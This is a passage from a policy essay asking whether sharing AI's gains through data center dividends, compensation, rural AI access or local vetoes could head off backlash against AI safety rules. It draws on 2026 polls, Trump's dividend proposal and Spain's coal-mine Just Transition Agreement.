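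Safety laws could also become more likely to provoke a revolt. Wisor wants outside experts to help judge when a model is ready for release. A law that let them block a release could delay a product that millions of people were waiting for, and the announcement would name the agency responsible.

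## Does sharing the gains prevent a backlash?

People who lose from a decision about AI might accept it more readily if they shared in the gains. A company or government could pay them, bring them AI tools they can use, or give them more say in the decision. Any of these might make data centers easier to build without protecting laws on frontier models from a backlash.

### Trump's data center dividend

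On September 29, 2026, after meeting about 40 technology leaders at the White House, President Trump said companies would be "very generous" to the towns and counties that host their data centers. He said teachers might get bonuses and residents might get "a dividend". Prokerala's *Trump pitches dividends from AI data centres* (2026), a news agency report, adds that he announced no formal program, funding requirement or way of distributing the money.

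Trump returned to the idea on October 21, less than two weeks before the midterms. In a social media post urging companies to "MAKE DEALS", he said they should pay the host community, individuals in it, or both, according to The News International's *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Trump says companies should pay 'dividend' to communities* (2026) reports his claim that "highly unpopular" data centers had become "extremely popular" after a financial deal. But he named no data center where this had happened and gave no amount, eligibility rules or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026).

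The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, had promoted the idea earlier. Its model was Alaska's Permanent Fund, which sends residents checks from oil, gas and mineral royalties, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). But Alaska shares public income, while Trump was asking private companies to give away their own.

The government has gone further on electricity costs. In February, officials were pressing companies for non-binding promises to pay for their own power supplies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks Vows From Tech Firms to Cover Data Center Costs* (2026). On December 3, Trump signed a law that makes large computing facilities pay all their assigned transmission costs. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that federal regulators have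 90 days to propose rules on sharing grid costs. The law protects households from a loss, which could remove one grievance, but it doesn't give them a share of the gains.

### What people say they would accept

Heatmap surveyed 2,500 registered voters in early to mid-October and published the results after the election. The University of Virginia asked a similar question in June, but only of the 2,642 respondents who didn't already support a local data center. Pollster David Shor tested a tax cut instead, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that criticized his poll.

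| Poll | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap News | One-time cash payment in exchange for a data center nearby | A majority would refuse any amount, and the median among the rest was about $10,000 |
| University of Virginia | One-time tax rebate for all local residents, as part of a deal with the local government | The median price of support was $10,000, but 22% would accept only more than $1 million |
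| Shor | 10% cut in property taxes | Support rose from 31% to 59%, and opposition fell from 44% to 18% |

Heatmap gave people the option to answer that no amount was enough. The average among those who named a price was as high as $146,000 because some of them entered $999,999, the highest figure the survey allowed.

It isn't clear why far more people refused outright in Heatmap's poll than in the university's. Heatmap's poll came four months later, so opinion had more time to harden, and a tax rebate for everybody may sound less like a bribe than cash does. The university also asked under what conditions people would support the project, which encourages them to name an amount.

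Buying support at these prices would be expensive. The University of Virginia calculated that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. In the invented county of 20,000 people, it would cost $200 million, or 20 years of the data center's full property tax. If people did what they told the university, the payment would win over half of the non-supporters and bring total support to almost 60%. The median price was higher, at $50,000, among people with household incomes above $150,000.

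Shor's offer seems much cheaper, but the Revolving Door Project argues that he made up the 10% figure. Shor pointed to Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers pay an unusually large share of the taxes. A cut of that size may be possible in a small place that gives no abatement. *Want an animal shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports that Ellendale, North Dakota, expects a data center to increase its tax base from $3.5 million to $37 million in three years. A county that has waived most of a data center's taxes has little money to return.

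These answers are all about hypothetical offers, and real ones have had a mixed reception. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, a developer proposed paying every household $10,000 if it could build a data center for Amazon, and some residents called the offer a bribe. A volunteer fire department in Osage County, Oklahoma, turned down $250,000 from Google, although that was more than the department's annual budget. In Saline, Michigan, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a recreation center, but the mayor told Hoplamazian that he didn't think the gift was "game-changing" for how residents felt about the project.

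People may also doubt that the money will come. In September, Trump separately promised $5,000 checks if his party won the midterms. Only 13% of voters thought he intended to send them, according to Political Wire's *Only 13% of Voters Buy Trump’s Promise of $5,000 Checks* (2026). *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes a February poll in which opinions about data centers also swung when the question associated the projects with Trump.

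### Spain's deal with its coal towns

A Spanish government gained votes in the towns where it closed coal mines. Pedro Sánchez's Socialist Party (PSOE) took office in June 2018 and wanted to end coal mining as part of its climate policy. That October, after six weeks of talks with unions, mining companies and provincial governments, it signed a "Just Transition Agreement". The agreement was to close 28 mines in Asturias, León and Teruel by the end of 2019 and provide €250 million for the affected areas through 2027.

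About 1,700 miners and subcontractors were going to lose their jobs. The agreement let miners retire early if they were over 48 or had 25 years of service. Younger ones got €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year worked, and retraining. The towns got money for new businesses and environmental restoration. The agreement became law in January 2019, three months before a national election.

Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, measured its effect by comparing 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces:

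Effect of the agreement = change in PSOE's vote share in mining municipalities − change in the other municipalities

PSOE's vote share moved in parallel in the mining municipalities and the comparison group across the four elections from 2008 to 2016. In 2019 it rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities, with an uncertainty range of about 0.5 to 3.1 points. The gain was largest close to the mines.

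An effect of 1.8 points is modest, but governing parties usually lose votes when jobs disappear. Bolet and colleagues cite a study that found the governing party's vote share fell by 1.6 points in Spanish municipalities where employers had moved work abroad. Their own study can't show what would have happened if PSOE had closed the mines without a deal. It also measures votes for a party, and some people may have voted for PSOE while still wanting the mines to stay open.

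Spread across all residents, the money was not especially generous. If the mining municipalities were average-sized for the study, €250 million comes to about €550 per resident, far below the $10,000 that Americans named.

### Why the results differ

Part of the contrast between Spain and the dividend is that Spain had passed a law before people voted, while Trump was describing money that nobody was obliged to pay. Heatmap treats the Republicans' losses as a sign that the dividend failed to move the public, but two weeks and a social media post are a poor test of whether paying people would.

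Even a real dividend would face an obstacle that Spain's deal didn't, because a town that refuses a data center keeps what it has. Refusing the Spanish deal probably wouldn't have saved the mines for long, since European Union rules had made state aid conditional on closing uncompetitive mines by the end of 2018. A dividend therefore has to be worth more to a town than the status quo, not just soften a loss that is coming anyway. But Saline suggests that people don't accept a project just because it seems inevitable. The surrounding township voted to block the data center, the developer sued, and the township settled. Residents were still trying to stop the project during construction, perhaps because they blamed the companies for forcing it on them.

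The loss is also harder to put a dollar value on. A miner's lost wages can be calculated, but opponents of data centers worry about their quality of life, which was the most important factor in the Salata Institute poll. In a randomized experiment in the *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, people judged landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants by the pros and cons of each facility, but their answers about data centers seemed to reflect their opinion of the AI industry. If so, paying people who live near a data center wouldn't address their objection.

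Payments to individuals don't seem to explain Spain's result either. If they did, PSOE should have gained most where the most miners lived, but Bolet and colleagues found no such pattern. Investment in the whole community may have mattered more, although their evidence comes from 11 interviews with negotiators and local observers. They also cite earlier studies in which people found shared benefits more appropriate than cash, and cash more like a bribe.

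The strongest clue is that the deal seems to have won more support where the unions that negotiated it had more members. PSOE gained about 1.8 points more in the mining towns of Asturias, where 31% of mining workers belonged to unions, than in those of León and Teruel, where about 20% did. The unions held local assemblies during and after the talks to explain the terms, and coal union representatives endorsed PSOE before the election. This comparison is fragile because the provinces may differ in many other ways, and the evidence weakened when the researchers adjusted for local conditions. Still, people heard about the offer from someone they already trusted. American data center towns rarely have a similar trusted group to explain a deal, and Google pressed an Osage County commissioner to sign nondisclosure agreements that would have kept him from explaining one.

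The Spanish payments supported a climate policy, the closure of the mines, while Trump's dividend would support construction. If the dividend worked, it would reduce the anger that politicians now use to argue for AI legislation, and might leave fewer people supporting safety rules.

The closest AI equivalent of the Spanish deal would be to compensate places that lose something because of a rule, such as towns like Jay, Maine, under a national pause on data centers. That could protect the rule from the people with the best reason to attack it. Canada's rebate failed to win over drivers who often didn't know they were getting it, and Milan's payments to drivers are weak evidence either way, but a few towns that had lost a project would be much easier to identify and negotiate with. Audits and incident reports place so little burden on users that there is nobody to compensate.

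### Bringing useful AI to rural areas

Rural places could also share in AI's gains by using it more, but some would need better internet access first. *We Need A Policy Agenda for Rural AI* (McNealy, 2023) gives health care as an example. About 4% of rural American hospitals closed between 2013 and 2020, which left patients traveling about 20 miles farther for inpatient care. Remote appointments, some of which use AI, might help, but nearly 17% of rural residents lacked reliable broadband in 2019. A 2021 law provided $65 billion for broadband and related programs, but McNealy warns that areas without good data on their coverage could fail to receive funding.

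Researchers at the University of Florida use machine learning to predict algal blooms that kill fish, and farmers use it to raise output and diagnose plant diseases. McNealy describes these uses but does not measure their benefits, such as bigger harvests or shorter waits for a doctor. Evaluators could give an AI tool to some clinics a year before others and compare patients' treatment in the two groups. They could also survey those patients about their views on AI and rules governing it, which would show whether benefiting from AI changes opinions.

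Wider use of AI doesn't always benefit the people it reaches. Some rural housing authorities use facial recognition to watch public housing tenants. Farm equipment collects data, usually on the supplier's terms, that others can use to draw conclusions about individuals and communities. People who encounter AI in these ways may come to dislike it more.

Higher AI use would probably not change support for regulation much. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, heavy users were only eight percentage points less likely than non-users to want more regulation. Even if AI use caused that whole difference, raising use in the most rural counties to the metropolitan level would lower the share wanting more regulation by only about one point.

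Using AI might raise support for AI itself more than that, but college students are among its heaviest users and its loudest critics. People who depend on AI also have more to lose from a law that delays the next version, so a successful access program could create opponents of strict safety rules where there are few today.

An access program could help reduce backlash against limits on who may use the strongest models. If companies or governments restrict a model that finds security flaws, a state could employ people to use it on behalf of small-town water utilities and hospitals. The utilities and hospitals would benefit from the model without each having to apply for access, and would have less reason to resent the limit.

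### Giving people a say

Residents often learn about a data center only after officials have spent months negotiating. In Emporia, Kansas, a regional development board worked quietly for eight months on a deal for a 1,000-acre campus, News From The States reports. Announcing projects earlier would remove the complaint about secrecy but might not reduce opposition, because residents would also have more time to organize.

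A local veto gives residents more power than a public hearing, because officials can hold a hearing and approve the project anyway. A veto forces the developer to make an offer that a majority will accept. Unlike a statewide ban, it also lets a place that wants a data center have one. The drawback is that many towns would use the veto, as the November votes suggest.

Community agreements are meant to make developers' promises binding. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and developers reached one of the first formal agreements of this kind for an American data center. The developers must use only clean energy, hire locally, publish yearly reports and pay $20 million into community development funds. Informal gifts aren't always enforceable. Daniel Metzger, a legal expert at Columbia University, told Hoplamazian that anti-bribery laws make it hard for officials to accept benefits explicitly in exchange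 for approval. But officials can write binding terms about harms that a project may cause, such as its use of water or electricity.

Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, described the evidence on community agreements as mixed, especially in smaller towns. Residents struggle to make a developer keep its promises, and the money can stop if the company goes bankrupt or sells the site. Ellendale's mayor, who did no formal negotiating, is mostly pleased with the results. The town has new tax revenue and lower electricity bills, but some rents have doubled.

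Spain offers the best evidence here that a fair process has an effect of its own, but the evidence is limited. The coal towns got money and negotiations together, so the study can't separate their effects. A better test would compare places that received similar payments, some after open negotiations and others after secret ones. Union members also had representatives who could speak for them and sign a deal, while the neighbors of a proposed data center may disagree about whether they want a deal at all.

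A fairer process for choosing data center sites would make AI governance in the broad sense more legitimate, but the benefit may not reach safety rules. Between early 2026 and the summer, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points to 61%, while broader views of AI stayed stable, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. Since opposition grew that quickly without changing opinions of AI, reducing it probably wouldn't change them much either.

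Safety rules could, in turn, make data centers more acceptable. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that the share of voters who would accept a local data center rose from 21% to 47% when the center came with such rules. This fits the University of Virginia's finding that people are judging the whole industry.

County commissioners can't offer those guardrails, though, so residents who want them would have to get them from a state legislature or Congress.
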